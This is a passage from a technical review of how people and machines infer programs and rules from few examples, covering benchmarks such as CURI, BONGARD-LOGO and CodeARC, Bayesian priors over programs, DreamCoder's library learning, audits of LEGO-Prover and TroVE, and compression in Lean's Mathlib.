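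Producing worthwhile tasks is harder than producing many of them. Alet and colleagues pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the C++ programs that run are meaningful, so they started from code people had written for a purpose. Szegedy saw the same problem in mathematics, where nobody has defined "interesting" well enough for a computer to search for interesting theorems.

An endless supply of training problems also makes scores harder to interpret. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that researchers can use unlimited training data or built-in knowledge to make a system as skilful as they like, and that this hides how well the system generalises. A domain that generates its own training problems is therefore excellent for making a system skilful, but that skill is weaker evidence that the system can learn something new from a few examples.

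### Does it have to be programs and proofs?

If the important property is that a few parts combine into endless new tasks, image tasks might have it too. Two benchmarks from 2020 kept the format of few-shot image classification but replaced object categories with compositional rules.

*CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) tests learners on rules about whole scenes, such as "all objects have the same colour" or "there is a blue object and the rest are triangles". A learner sees five scenes that fit the rule and 20 that do not, then has to decide whether new scenes fit. In the harder version, the researchers generated the 20 negative scenes from a closely related rule that also fits the five positive ones, so superficial resemblance is little help. Several rules often fit the examples, and a good learner has to weigh them all.

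A small grammar of properties, counts and logical terms generated the 14,929 rules. Vedantam and colleagues then divided them so that the test would require particular kinds of new combination. In one division, no training rule mentions both "red" and "rubber". In another, the training rules have at most ten symbols and the test rules have more. To measure how much a division demands, they defined the compositionality gap:

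gap = M(strong) − M(weak)

Here M is a score such as accuracy, and "strong" and "weak" are two ideal reasoners. Each weighs every rule on its list by how well the rule fits the examples and how simple it is. The weak reasoner's list contains only the training rules, while the strong reasoner's list also contains the test rules. The photograph tests lacked a reference point like the weak reasoner's score, which shows how well a learner could do by choosing perfectly among the training rules.

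When the best networks received each scene as a list of symbols, they generally beat the weak reasoner but scored well below the strong one. On new combinations of properties and counts, they did worse than even the weak reasoner. Some of the shortfall was unrelated to combining parts, since the networks missed the ideal score even when the test rules were the same as the training rules. Perception also mattered a great deal. On new combinations of properties such as colour and material, one simple type of network scored 52.7% with symbols and 34.4% with images (in mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks fitting scenes above others). The strong reasoner's score is more of a ceiling than a fair target, because the strong reasoner already has the test rules on its list, while a network has to construct them.

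*BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents 12,000 puzzles modelled on a hundred that the Russian computer scientist M. M. Bongard designed by hand in the 1960s. The solver sees six drawings that follow a rule and six that break it, then decides whether a new drawing follows it. Each shape is the output of a short program in LOGO, a language whose commands move a "turtle" that draws a line as it goes. The solver must interpret the same feature differently in different puzzles. Crossing lines count as four long lines in one puzzle and six shorter ones in another, and a zigzag edge may be essential in one and irrelevant in another.

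The table gives accuracy on the test puzzles, where guessing gets 50%. The prototypical network classifies a drawing by comparing its features with the average features of each group, without changing any weights.

| Test puzzles | Best network | Prototypical network | Careful participants | Hasty participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes from longer programs than in training | 66.3% | 64.6% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
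| New pairs of shapes | 73.3% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| New pairs of abstract properties | 63.9% | 62.4% | 90.7% (with the row below) | 71.0% (with the row below) |
| A new abstract property | 65.4% | 65.4% | | |

People did much better than these networks, although the comparison slightly favors the people. Only twelve took part, and Nie and colleagues split them into two groups by how carefully they had followed the instructions, judging by the time they spent. On abstract properties, the hasty group scored only about six to seven points higher than the best network.

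Nie and colleagues concluded that learning to learn is crucial for generalising to new concepts, because most of the meta-learning methods beat the two methods without meta-learning. But the prototypical network, with its features fixed, came within two points of the best score in every row. The puzzles were much harder for networks than photographs of new objects, but a higher score still did not mean that a method adapted more at test time.

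These benchmarks resemble program synthesis. A CURI rule is a short expression that is true or false for any scene, so a solver is in effect inferring a program. The main difference is that the solver never has to write the program down. With only two possible answers, a guess or a partly correct rule will often give the right one, whereas a task that requires the program itself is much harder to pass by luck.

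Davidson and Walker (2019), in *Towards Fluid Machine Intelligence*, wanted machines to produce answers for a similar reason, but in a very different domain. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which draws on learned knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Davidson and Walker argued that one-shot learning and meta-learning, as researchers then practised them, demonstrated only the crystallised kind. They proposed testing machines on the non-verbal picture puzzles that some American schools use to select gifted children. In their hardest challenge, the machine must generate the missing picture instead of choosing it from a list, so it cannot find the answer by elimination. Programs and proofs must also be generated, but they require much learned knowledge, which such puzzles are designed to avoid. This is a serious objection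 to using them as tests of general intelligence, although a tester can reduce it by supplying the necessary definitions.

### Three scores and AI safety

Miranda and colleagues thought that efforts like CURI were valuable, but expected more from Chollet's approach because it deliberately quantified general intelligence. In their view, a benchmark should come with an explicit long-term goal and a way to measure progress towards it. They therefore asked researchers to report three scores together:

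1. absolute performance, to ensure that a system is useful
2. general skill acquisition, to ensure that it is flexible and generally intelligent
3. AI safety, to ensure good outcomes.

Reporting the first two scores together would separate accuracy from learning at test time, which the image tests did not do. As a starting point for the second score, the 2021 paper offered only the change in a network's internal representation (dCCA), which is an unreliable guide to useful learning. A better measure was still needed in 2026, when Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* named learning as one of five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation and announced a competition to design new tests.

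The third score, safety, had no definition. An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Study of Meta-Learning* (2020), left measuring safety to future work. Burden and Hernandez Orallo came closer in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, proposing to measure generality, capability and control separately. They worked out the metrics for simple agents in a toy environment, which is still far from a safety score for a large neural network.

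Few-shot learning seemed relevant to safety because some researchers expected it to lead to general intelligence. Miranda and colleagues described it as arguably one of the basic building blocks. *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, a 2019 workshop talk, called algorithms that learn to create AI the fastest path to truly powerful systems. If that is right, meta-learning researchers are among the first who could notice a dangerous development, and Miranda argued that their field was the right place to introduce safety metrics as early as possible. Few-shot learning also raises a more immediate safety concern, because a system that learns quickly can acquire abilities after its developers have finished testing it. A test of what it can do today may miss what it could do after a few examples.

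Theorem proving had a second connection to safety. Miranda (2020), in *Sketching*, suggested that automated proof could help create safe AI, because people can understand and trust a system with provable guarantees. Szegedy later made a related case for formal verification as a path to safety, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*. Such a guarantee would be valuable, but someone would first have to define safe behaviour formally.

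## How can a few examples pin down a program?

Any finite set of input-output examples fits infinitely many programs, because two programs can agree on every example and still differ on the next input. A learner that treated these programs alike could not choose between them. The usual explanation of how people and machines choose has three parts: a language that determines which programs are possible, a prior that favours some of them (usually the short ones), and examples that rule out the programs they contradict.

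### A worked case

Suppose the first example is [3,1,2] → [1,2,3]. Sorting the list gives this output, as does moving the first item to the end or always writing [1,2,3]. Suppose also that no other program in the language fits and that these three are 3, 5 and 12 bits long. A common prior gives a program the weight 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves its weight.

For programs that always give the same output for the same input, Bayes' rule takes a simple form, which Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, set out. If a program f fits all the examples D, then

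P(f | D) = P(f) / Σ P(g)

where the sum runs over every program g that fits D. If f gets even one example wrong, its probability is zero.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | After [3,1,2] → [1,2,3] | After [5,4,9] → [4,5,9] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 3 bits | 1/8 | about 80% | 100% |
| Move the first item to the end | 5 bits | 1/32 | about 20% | 0% |
| Always output [1,2,3] | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | about 0.2% | 0% |

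Examples never change the relative odds of two programs that both fit them. Sorting starts out four times as probable as moving the first item, and it stays that way until an example rules one of them out. The pair [9,1,5] → [1,5,9] would not have ruled out either, since both programs produce it. A few well-chosen examples can therefore rule out more programs than many carelessly chosen ones.

The result also depends heavily on the language. Sorting takes only 3 bits if the language has a short name for it. In a language where moving the first item takes 3 bits and sorting takes 12, the odds after the first example would be 512 to 1 in favour of moving the first item. The second example eliminates that program in either language, so the choice of language matters most when there are few examples, as in a few-shot test.

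### How many examples does it take?

Chan and Cotterell consider a learner that chooses its own inputs, asks for the correct outputs, and stops once one candidate has more than half of the probability. Each candidate is a group of programs that agree on a fixed sample of inputs, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs agree on every input. They prove that the number of questions, T, has the limit

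T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

Here p is the target's probability before the first question (at most a half), and γ is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that an answer can carry. If γ is one bit, the learner never asks a question for which it assigns any answer a probability above 50%. Finding a target with a probability of 1/4,096 then takes at most 12 questions, or at most four if every answer carries at least three bits. The formula does not depend on the number of programs in the language, so a few examples can be enough even when there are infinitely many possible programs.

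The limit applies to how soon the learner stops, and the learner may stop at the wrong program. This happens whenever a wrong program fits all the answers and had a higher prior probability than the target. A learner with a bad prior can therefore become confident in a wrong program after very few examples.

### Language models as priors

Flash Fill only has to search a small language, but Python has far too many programs to list. Chan and Cotterell therefore sampled candidates from a language model and used the model's probabilities as the prior. They tested the method on the benchmark from *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), in which a model must reconstruct 1,114 Python functions of between 2 and 74 lines. In the original set-up, the model starts with ten examples and can request more, up to a total of 30. It can also make up to two submissions to a tester that searches for an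 input on which the submitted program fails.

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models in early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, reconstructed 52.7% of the functions. When they left the original function names in place, such as `is_palindrome`, its score rose to 59.5%, and all the other models improved too. The models are old now, but the comparison is still useful. A name adds no input-output pairs, but it makes some programs more plausible than others, so a solver that uses it needs less evidence from the examples.

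Chan and Cotterell used six smaller open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights. Choosing the most informative inputs raised accuracy for five of them, compared with letting the model choose the inputs. The largest gain was from 11.3% to 33.2%, while the sixth model fell from 26.4% to 22.6%. All six models were overconfident. The candidate to which a model gave the highest initial probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. The researchers point out that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the same priors might do better on other tasks.

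World knowledge can also make up for missing examples. One spreadsheet task in Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that copies the last word before the bracket fits this example, but it would turn "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: Jersey". The paper's method generates many programs that fit the examples and runs them on the inputs the user wants to process. Where the outputs differ, a language model picks the most sensible one, and the method discards every program that produced a different output. At each step, it chooses the input that would eliminate the most programs in the worst case. This improved accuracy by up to 196% in relative terms on four sets of tasks. The language model's choices act as extra examples, although nobody has checked that they are correct, and some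 of the evidence about the rule comes from the model's knowledge of American states.

### A benchmark mined from real code

Alet and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark, PROGRES, because existing collections of program tasks were either small and handmade or consisted of random programs in restricted languages. Competition programs are realistic, but whole solutions were too complex for the systems of the time, and the millions of programs on Codeforces solve only about 5,500 different problems. Cutting the solutions into pieces gave shorter tasks and many more of them. They gathered about 300,000 C++ solutions, of which their software could process about 60,000. A piece's inputs are the variables it needs from earlier lines, and its output is the variable that its last line changes. They deleted any lines that did not affect the output, then merged equivalent pieces from the same competition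 problem. Tests can show that two pieces differ, and an automated prover can show that they are equivalent.

This produced 274,612 tasks with an average of 3.3 lines of code. People designed the original test inputs to catch faulty solutions, so the examples often cover unusual cases and are more informative than random ones. The team assigned each competition entirely to either training or testing.

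The program-writing and direct-prediction models both start from BART, a language model that can be used with or without its earlier training on general text. The table shows the share of tasks each solved with ten examples.

| What the model had besides the examples | Writes a program | Predicts outputs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.5% | 10.7% |
| A description of the competition problem | 37.0% | 11.6% |
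| Earlier training on text | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| Both | 45.6% | 25.9% |

All the models had also trained on the benchmark's own training tasks. For the program-writing version, the description and the earlier training together added 13.1 percentage points, about ten times as much as going from five examples to ten. Both help the model guess which programs are likely, so the gain seems to come more from a better prior than from better use of the examples.

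The two versions were much closer on individual outputs, where the program-writing model got 60.2% right and the direct one 52.1%. A correct program gets all ten outputs right, whereas a direct predictor can make a new mistake on each. The advantage also depended on clean training code. Direct prediction did better in early experiments, before the team deleted the unnecessary lines. The exact scores differ on a larger, more varied version of the dataset that the team released later.

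### Learning to guess the rules

A solver that will face many related tasks can learn which programs to try first. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020) trained a network to do this for small artificial languages. In one of them, "dax" means a red circle, and "kiki" swaps the order of the parts on either side of it. The learner sees 14 instructions with their outputs and has to carry out ten new ones.

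Each training episode used a random set of rules from a large family to generate examples, and the network learned to recover the rules from the examples. Through this meta-learning, the network learns which rules are likely. On a new task, it proposes a program, which is a set of rules, and a checker applies the rules to every example. If any output is wrong, the network proposes another set, up to about 1,000 in 30 seconds.

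The complete system got 98.75% of the new instructions right. Without the repeated guessing and checking, it got 37.5%. A neural meta-learner that trained on the same kind of episodes but predicted the outputs directly got 25%. The system had trained on languages with two to four of the more complex rules (like the one for "kiki"), yet it was 96.0% accurate with seven such rules and 77.5% with 13. The number of examples affected accuracy in the way the Bayesian account predicts. With too few examples, several sets of rules fitted them, and some of those sets gave wrong answers to the new instructions. With 50 or more, the risk of a mistake fell below 1%.

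On SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump around left", the system was 100% accurate in all four tests, including one that required longer outputs than any in the examples. It worked from 100 examples at a time. The direct meta-learner scored below 1% after equally general training. Methods that searched the same family of rules without a well-trained network also scored almost nothing, so writing explicit rules was not enough. However, Nye and colleagues had adjusted the family of rules to make sure it contained SCAN's, though the network still had to find them among a great many others.

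In the third test, which was closer to ordinary life, the system learned to read number words from the basic words and a few combinations, such as "forty five" for 45. Its training rules imitated English, Spanish and Chinese. Of the six other languages tested, it scored 100% on Japanese, Italian and Korean, 94.5% on Greek, 75.5% on French and 69.5% on Vietnamese. Direct prediction was less accurate on all six, scoring between 36.6% and 89.0%.

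### Networks that write no program

Later work with a better network than the one in Nye's comparison showed that a learner doesn't have to write its rules down. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used the same kind of artificial language, again with 14 examples and ten new instructions. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 episodes with different rules. With its weights frozen, the trained network reads the examples and a new instruction together and produces the answer directly.

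The 25 people in the experiment gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs made no mistakes. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The network's errors also resembled people's, but that is weaker evidence, because the researchers had deliberately mixed human-like errors into its training at about the rate they had observed.

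The network did have trouble with kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on. On SCAN, its error rate was 0.22% when it had to use "jump" in new combinations, but 100% when the outputs were longer than in training. Nye's system could handle the longer outputs because a correct rule works at any length. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Lake and Baroni prepared their network for SCAN only by switching the meanings of words, whereas Nye's system was trained on many different sets of rules. Both methods depended heavily on training tasks that resembled the test. Explicit rules seem to help most when a new case is longer or more complex than the training cases.

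Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, made a better-controlled comparison using the grid puzzles of ARC. They fine-tuned the same language model in two ways on the same 100,000 synthetic puzzles. One version writes Python programs and keeps those that reproduce all the examples, and the other predicts the answer grid directly. (They call these methods induction and transduction, while Alet's group used "induction" for direct prediction.)

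The program-writing version solved 18.8% of the test puzzles and the direct version 15.3%, but most of the puzzles they solved were solved by only one of them. Trying programs first and falling back on direct prediction solved 26.5%. The pattern held when Li and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, so it was not just luck. Programs were better for counting and for combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. When a weaker model wrote the descriptions of the training puzzles, direct prediction solved more of the test puzzles than programs did, 13.5% compared with 11.1%.

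Programs may therefore have a much larger lead in Alet's benchmark partly because its tasks all began as code. Either method could in principle learn to solve any of these puzzles, but each makes some solutions easier to find than others, so each has its own prior. About 9% of the Python programs that reproduced every example still gave the wrong answer to the test grid, which shows that the examples did not always determine the rule.

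### How people learn list functions

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people had to infer programs that turn one list of numbers into another. On each trial, a participant saw an input list, typed a predicted output, and then saw the correct one. Each person attempted ten programs, with 11 trials for each. Earlier examples stayed on the screen, and a single typing error made an answer wrong. The analysis covers 389 people, most of whom had little or no programming experience, and focuses on 100 programs, with about 16 people attempting each one.

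The researchers counted a function as learned once a person stopped making mistakes on it. For half of the functions, at least one person learned the rule after a single example, and for 99%, at least one did so within eight trials. At least half of the participants learned 54% of the functions within eight trials. Accuracy averaged 52.1% and ranged from 4.2% to 86.8% across functions. People with substantial programming experience averaged 53% and people with none 49%, so the task did not depend much on knowing a programming language.

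Almost everyone worked out "repeat every item twice" within three examples. About half never worked out a rule that outputs the third, second and first items, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items. The second rule takes longer to describe, so this difference fits a prior in favour of short programs. Rule and colleagues excluded 106 people for apparent lack of effort, partly because of low scores, which could have inflated the results. However, in a replication with participants from a different website, they excluded only one person and average accuracy was higher.

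People's priors are easiest to see when there are no examples. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other participants to guess the outputs for seven made-up instructions without showing them any. Seventeen gave answers that followed the same three principles: each word stands for one symbol, the symbols keep the order of the words, and different instructions have different meanings. These assumptions often help with a real language, but they produce wrong answers when a word like "kiki" reverses the order.

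A preference for short programs does not explain how people find one so quickly. The median response in Rule's experiment took 14.7 seconds, enough for perhaps 30 conscious guesses at half a second each. Fleet, a program-learning model that makes small random changes to its current guess, matched people's accuracy with 500,000 search steps per trial but fell far behind with 5,000. Rule's model, MPL, still performed within the human range with 20 steps.

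MPL searches over programs that revise other programs. To find the odd rule with the number 4, it stores the examples as they are, then merges them by keeping what they have in common and replacing the differences with variables. The resulting program is long, but the instructions for producing it are short. Fleet could have found the same programs, so MPL's advantage comes from a language in which the right answers are easier to reach. The researchers built in this advantage by choosing MPL's operations by hand and picking many of the functions to suit them. MPL got no answers right on 12 functions that involve repetition, including finding the largest number and reversing a list, on which people did well.

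Predicting human learning well with programs does not establish that people have programs in their heads. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task in which people learn from labelled objects what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means, for example "blue or small, but not both". The best earlier models of this task were Bayesian ones that build rules from a supplied set of logical operations. Large language models, which have no such set built in, fitted people's answers at least as well. They also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they are probably not just carrying out the Bayesian procedure in another form.

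MPL and the Bayesian models also have a fixed set of basic operations, while people add to theirs as they learn. Someone who has worked out how to reverse a list can name the procedure, and a rule that uses it then becomes a much shorter program.

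## Do people and machines succeed by building and reusing abstractions?

Naming a useful procedure can save a lot of searching, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a language has 10 primitives (basic operations) and a problem's solution takes 12 steps. If any primitive can fill any step, the solution is one of 10^12 candidates. Now suppose a four-step routine occurs twice in the solution, and the learner has already stored it as an eleventh primitive. The solution then takes six steps, and there are only 11^6, or about 1.8 million, programs of that length. The routine itself may have been easy to find. If it was all an earlier problem needed, it was one of 10,000 four-step programs.

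If the solution doesn't contain the routine, it still takes 12 steps, and the extra primitive makes the search about three times larger. One useless routine therefore does little harm, but many can cancel out the benefit. With 90 stored routines and 10 original primitives, even the six-step solution is one of 100^6 candidates, or 10^12, which is as many as there are 12-step candidates using only the original primitives. A library helps only if the learner is selective about what it stores or can tell which routines a problem is likely to need.

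The case for testing machines on programs and proofs assumes that a machine must create and reuse abstractions to succeed. The arithmetic shows why reuse could help, but only empirical evidence can show whether successful machines actually work this way.

### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that grows its own library. It starts with a set of primitives and typically 100 to 200 training tasks, then repeats three phases:

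1. **Solving.** For each task, the system tries programs in order of probability, as estimated by a neural network (the recogniser) that has looked at the task's examples. It keeps up to five of the best programs that work.
2. **Compression.** The system rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for parts that they share, and adds the most useful parts to the library.
3. **Dreaming.** The system assembles random programs from the library and runs them to create new tasks, called dreams. It solves these, then trains the recogniser to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from dreams and half from real tasks that it has already solved.

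In the compression phase, the system tries to minimise

length(library) + Σ length(solution to each task, written using the library)

where length is measured in bits. A new routine therefore has to save more in the solutions than it adds to the library. Under a prior that favours short programs, adding a routine also makes every program that uses it more probable, so the system is learning its prior from experience.

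The rewriting matters because solutions can share an idea without sharing any obvious text. In one example, the system has solved "double every number in the list" and "subtract one from every number" with two clumsy programs. Rewriting them reveals a common function, known to programmers as `map`, which applies any given operation to every item in a list. This example has about 10^14 possible rewritings, but the system represents them all compactly and can search them in minutes.

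The difficulty of the search is roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. The library reduces depth but increases breadth, and the recogniser brings breadth down again by ruling out unlikely choices.

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building on functions it had already learned. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This solution has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

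On 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, are better evidence about reuse. In every domain compared, the full system solved more new tasks than the versions without compression or without dreaming. It also beat versions that stored whole solutions without looking for shared parts. The full system solved nearly all the new tasks in drawing pictures and building block towers, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%.

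Ellis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.79 between library depth and the share of tasks solved. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because both tend to increase during training. The ablations show that reuse can cause success, at least when the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. In most of these domains, the researchers had split one collection of tasks in half for training and testing.

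Two successors focus on the compression phase. Stitch, the system in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), repeatedly picks the routine that saves the most code across a collection of programs. *LILO* (2023) combines this kind of compression with a language model and documents the routines, which makes them easier to interpret.

### What people save for later

In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) watched 60 people build their own libraries. The participants reproduced a series of black-and-white patterns by combining a few simple shapes with seven operations, such as adding, overlapping and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later use, and 58 of them saved at least one.

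People needed about four operations per pattern on average, compared with about nine for programs that used only the original shapes and operations. The patterns became more complex during the experiment, but people's solutions stayed about the same length. A computer search that stored nothing used up its search budget on the seventh pattern in one experiment and the ninth in the other.

The experiments also tested how people choose what to save, and people seem to save what they expect to need. DreamCoder instead stores whatever would have shortened its solutions so far. This works well if each new pattern extends an earlier one, as in the first experiment, where people and a DreamCoder-style model chose about equally useful helpers. In the second experiment, each group of four patterns shared a hidden component, and building on the previous pattern was less efficient. Here people's helpers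 compressed the whole series, including patterns they had not yet seen, better than those chosen by the DreamCoder-style model or by GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

That comparison favours people a little, because it uses the helpers that participants created most often, which filters out individual mistakes. Hernandez Cano and colleagues have not built a model that predicts future tasks and chooses helpers to suit them, so the explanation remains somewhat imprecise.

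Other experiments support the idea that people store and reuse parts. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) reports that people care more about keeping a program compact than about limiting the number of actions it produces. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, people drew different conclusions from the same evidence when they saw it in a different order. A model that stores earlier conclusions and builds on them explained this, while a standard Bayesian model with a fixed set of concepts did not.

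People's abstractions may resemble DreamCoder's. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) found that patterns people described briefly in their own words also tended to have short programs once DreamCoder had learned a library. For example, people wrote "U shape" where DreamCoder's program used a library function for that shape.

### Do language models use their libraries?

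Language models made it much easier to build systems that write and store their own routines. One of the best known is *LEGO-Prover* (2023), which translates ordinary mathematical proofs into Isabelle, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Its "prover" retrieves lemmas from a library and uses them to write a proof, while its "evolver" proves lemmas that the prover has requested and rewrites existing ones to make them more general. The library grew to 22,532 items, and the system achieved the best results of its time on miniF2F, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. The paper describes many of the stored lemmas as broadly applicable.

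Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked the logs to see whether the system had used any of these lemmas more than once. Only 1,233 had appeared in prompts that led to successful proofs. Of those, one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. When they searched only for a lemma's name, to allow for small edits, the number reused rose to six.

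In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers ran LEGO-Prover again with three newer models. The table combines the counts from both studies.

| Model | Successful proofs | Lemmas in the prompts | Lemmas reused word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (original logs) | 495 | 1,233 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 189 | 583 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 185 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 20 | 75 | 0 |

The LEGO-Prover paper said that many lemmas were useful as examples to imitate, even when the prover could not copy them directly. The 2025 study tested this by measuring how much of a lemma's text had to be deleted or replaced to match part of a solution. Lemmas the prover had seen were closer to its solutions than lemmas it had not seen, so it made some use of them. But they were no more likely than unseen lemmas to resemble two different solutions. The system seems to have written lemmas that suited one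 problem and were of little use for others.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues argue that LEGO-Prover's high scores came from computing power rather than from its library. They compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has no library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with the GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini. On a fifth of the test problems, GPT-4o solved 29.3% with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with the simpler method when both had the same number of attempts. When both had the same budget, LEGO-Prover's figure fell to 23.8%. With GPT-4o-mini on the full test, LEGO-Prover scored lower than the simpler method even before the adjustment for cost.

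The 2024 audit found much the same in TroVE, which stores Python functions for solving mathematical word problems. Across 3,201 questions, TroVE reused a learned function in a correct answer three times. It reused two simple functions, one that checked whether a number was prime and one that checked whether it was a perfect square. When the researchers prevented reuse but allowed the same number of attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) also attributes TroVE's advantage to its larger computing budget.

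These audits are convincing about the two systems, but they do not show that language models cannot learn a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the word problems were too varied to share many useful functions beyond those already in Python's standard libraries. Their test of LEGO-Prover without shared lemmas covered only 12 problems, so a library had little chance to become useful. The systems might have done better on a long series of related tasks, like those given to DreamCoder.

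Newer systems have produced more encouraging results. In *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026), a library shared across problems worked better than a separate library for each one. The gap was wider at larger computing budgets, so extra computing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) compared a carefully selected library with one that accumulated code as the system moved through a series of small game worlds. The selected library helped the system more in earlier worlds and in worlds kept out of training. It was also 2.3 times smaller in one set of games and 1.6 times smaller in the other. The accumulating library did better on later worlds in one of the games. Overall, these results fit the arithmetic, in which unused routines make the search harder.

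### How much do definitions compress mathematics?

Mathlib, the standard library for Lean, is a much larger example of people building on named pieces. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, calculated how long its entries would be if people had never named anything. They started from a map of which definitions and theorems refer to which others, covering more than 460,000 entries. The basic elements of Lean have a length of 1. For every other entry u, the "unwrapped" length is

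|u| = Σ wᵢ|vᵢ|

where the vᵢ are the entries that u refers to and wᵢ is the number of times it refers to each. For example, a definition that uses one basic element three times has length 3. A theorem that refers to this definition twice and to a basic element once has length 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

The longest entry in Mathlib has an unwrapped length of about 10^104. Entries build on up to 300 layers of earlier ones, and each layer roughly doubles the unwrapped length. But the typical length of an entry as written stays between about 50 and 120 tokens (words and symbols) at nearly every depth.

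Aksenov and colleagues compare this with ordinary place notation. A million takes a million tally marks but only seven digits, because each position in 1,000,000 stands for ten times the one to its right. Their mathematical models suggest that such savings are possible only for some kinds of expression. When only the number of each symbol matters, as with tally marks, a few well-chosen names can shorten expressions exponentially. When order also matters and symbols can occur in any order, most strings have no pattern to exploit. Even if the number of names grows polynomially with the length of the strings they stand for, they shorten the hardest strings by no more than a constant factor.

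They conclude that the mathematics people value is a small, unusually compressible part of all provable mathematics. Much of the rest probably has no short proofs. For instance, proving that no assignment of true and false values satisfies a typical large logical formula may require checking an enormous number of cases, whatever definitions one invents. So the case for abstraction applies mainly to the kind of mathematics people do.

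The figure of 10^104 is easy to overinterpret. If each entry in a library refers about twice to the layer below, unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, whether or not the entries are useful. One seven-token entry in Mathlib has an unwrapped length of 10^48 but only abbreviates something that was already there. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which entries are responsible for the compression. The benefit may also vary by subject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), a companion paper, suggests that a self-contained set of reusable lemmas is harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra.

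Still, it is hard to imagine anyone doing modern mathematics without these layers. A machine that proves theorems with Mathlib benefits from them too, but people chose most of them.

### Reuse in machine-written proofs

By 2026, machines had written enough formal mathematics for researchers to study how the machines organise it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, containing about 36,000 theorems.

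One of the measurements concerns intermediate claims, which a proof establishes along the way and then uses. If the proof of a claim has size p and the main proof uses the claim u times, naming it makes the whole proof shorter when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1

The left side is the repetition avoided, and the right side is the length added by naming the claim. Naming a claim of size 10 that is used twice avoids 10 units of repetition and adds 3. Naming a claim that is used only once never shortens the proof, although it may make the proof easier to read.

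Intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's library larger, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The AI-written proofs also left more repetition. Aryal estimated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece appeared only once. Proofs in OpenAI's library achieved 31% of this reduction, and those in Mathlib achieved 73%. Part of the gap comes from automated tools, which insert long, repetitive passages that no author can tidy up. Among proofs that did not use such tools, the figures were 55% and 86%.

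Mathlib is a demanding standard because its contributors review and polish the proofs. Two less polished human research projects still achieved 82% on proofs without automated tools, so polish does not explain the whole difference. A more serious limitation is that the method counts only exact repetition. A mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that applies to many different cases, and the method cannot detect those savings.

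The results also look quite different for whole projects. Replacing every use of a project's own lemmas with their full proofs would make the typical OpenAI project about 2.8 times as long and the typical Mathlib project about 2.1 times as long. The difference is not statistically significant, but there is no sign that OpenAI's system reuses its own lemmas less than people do. Unlike LEGO-Prover, these systems evidently do create and reuse lemmas, even though they organise individual proofs rather wastefully.

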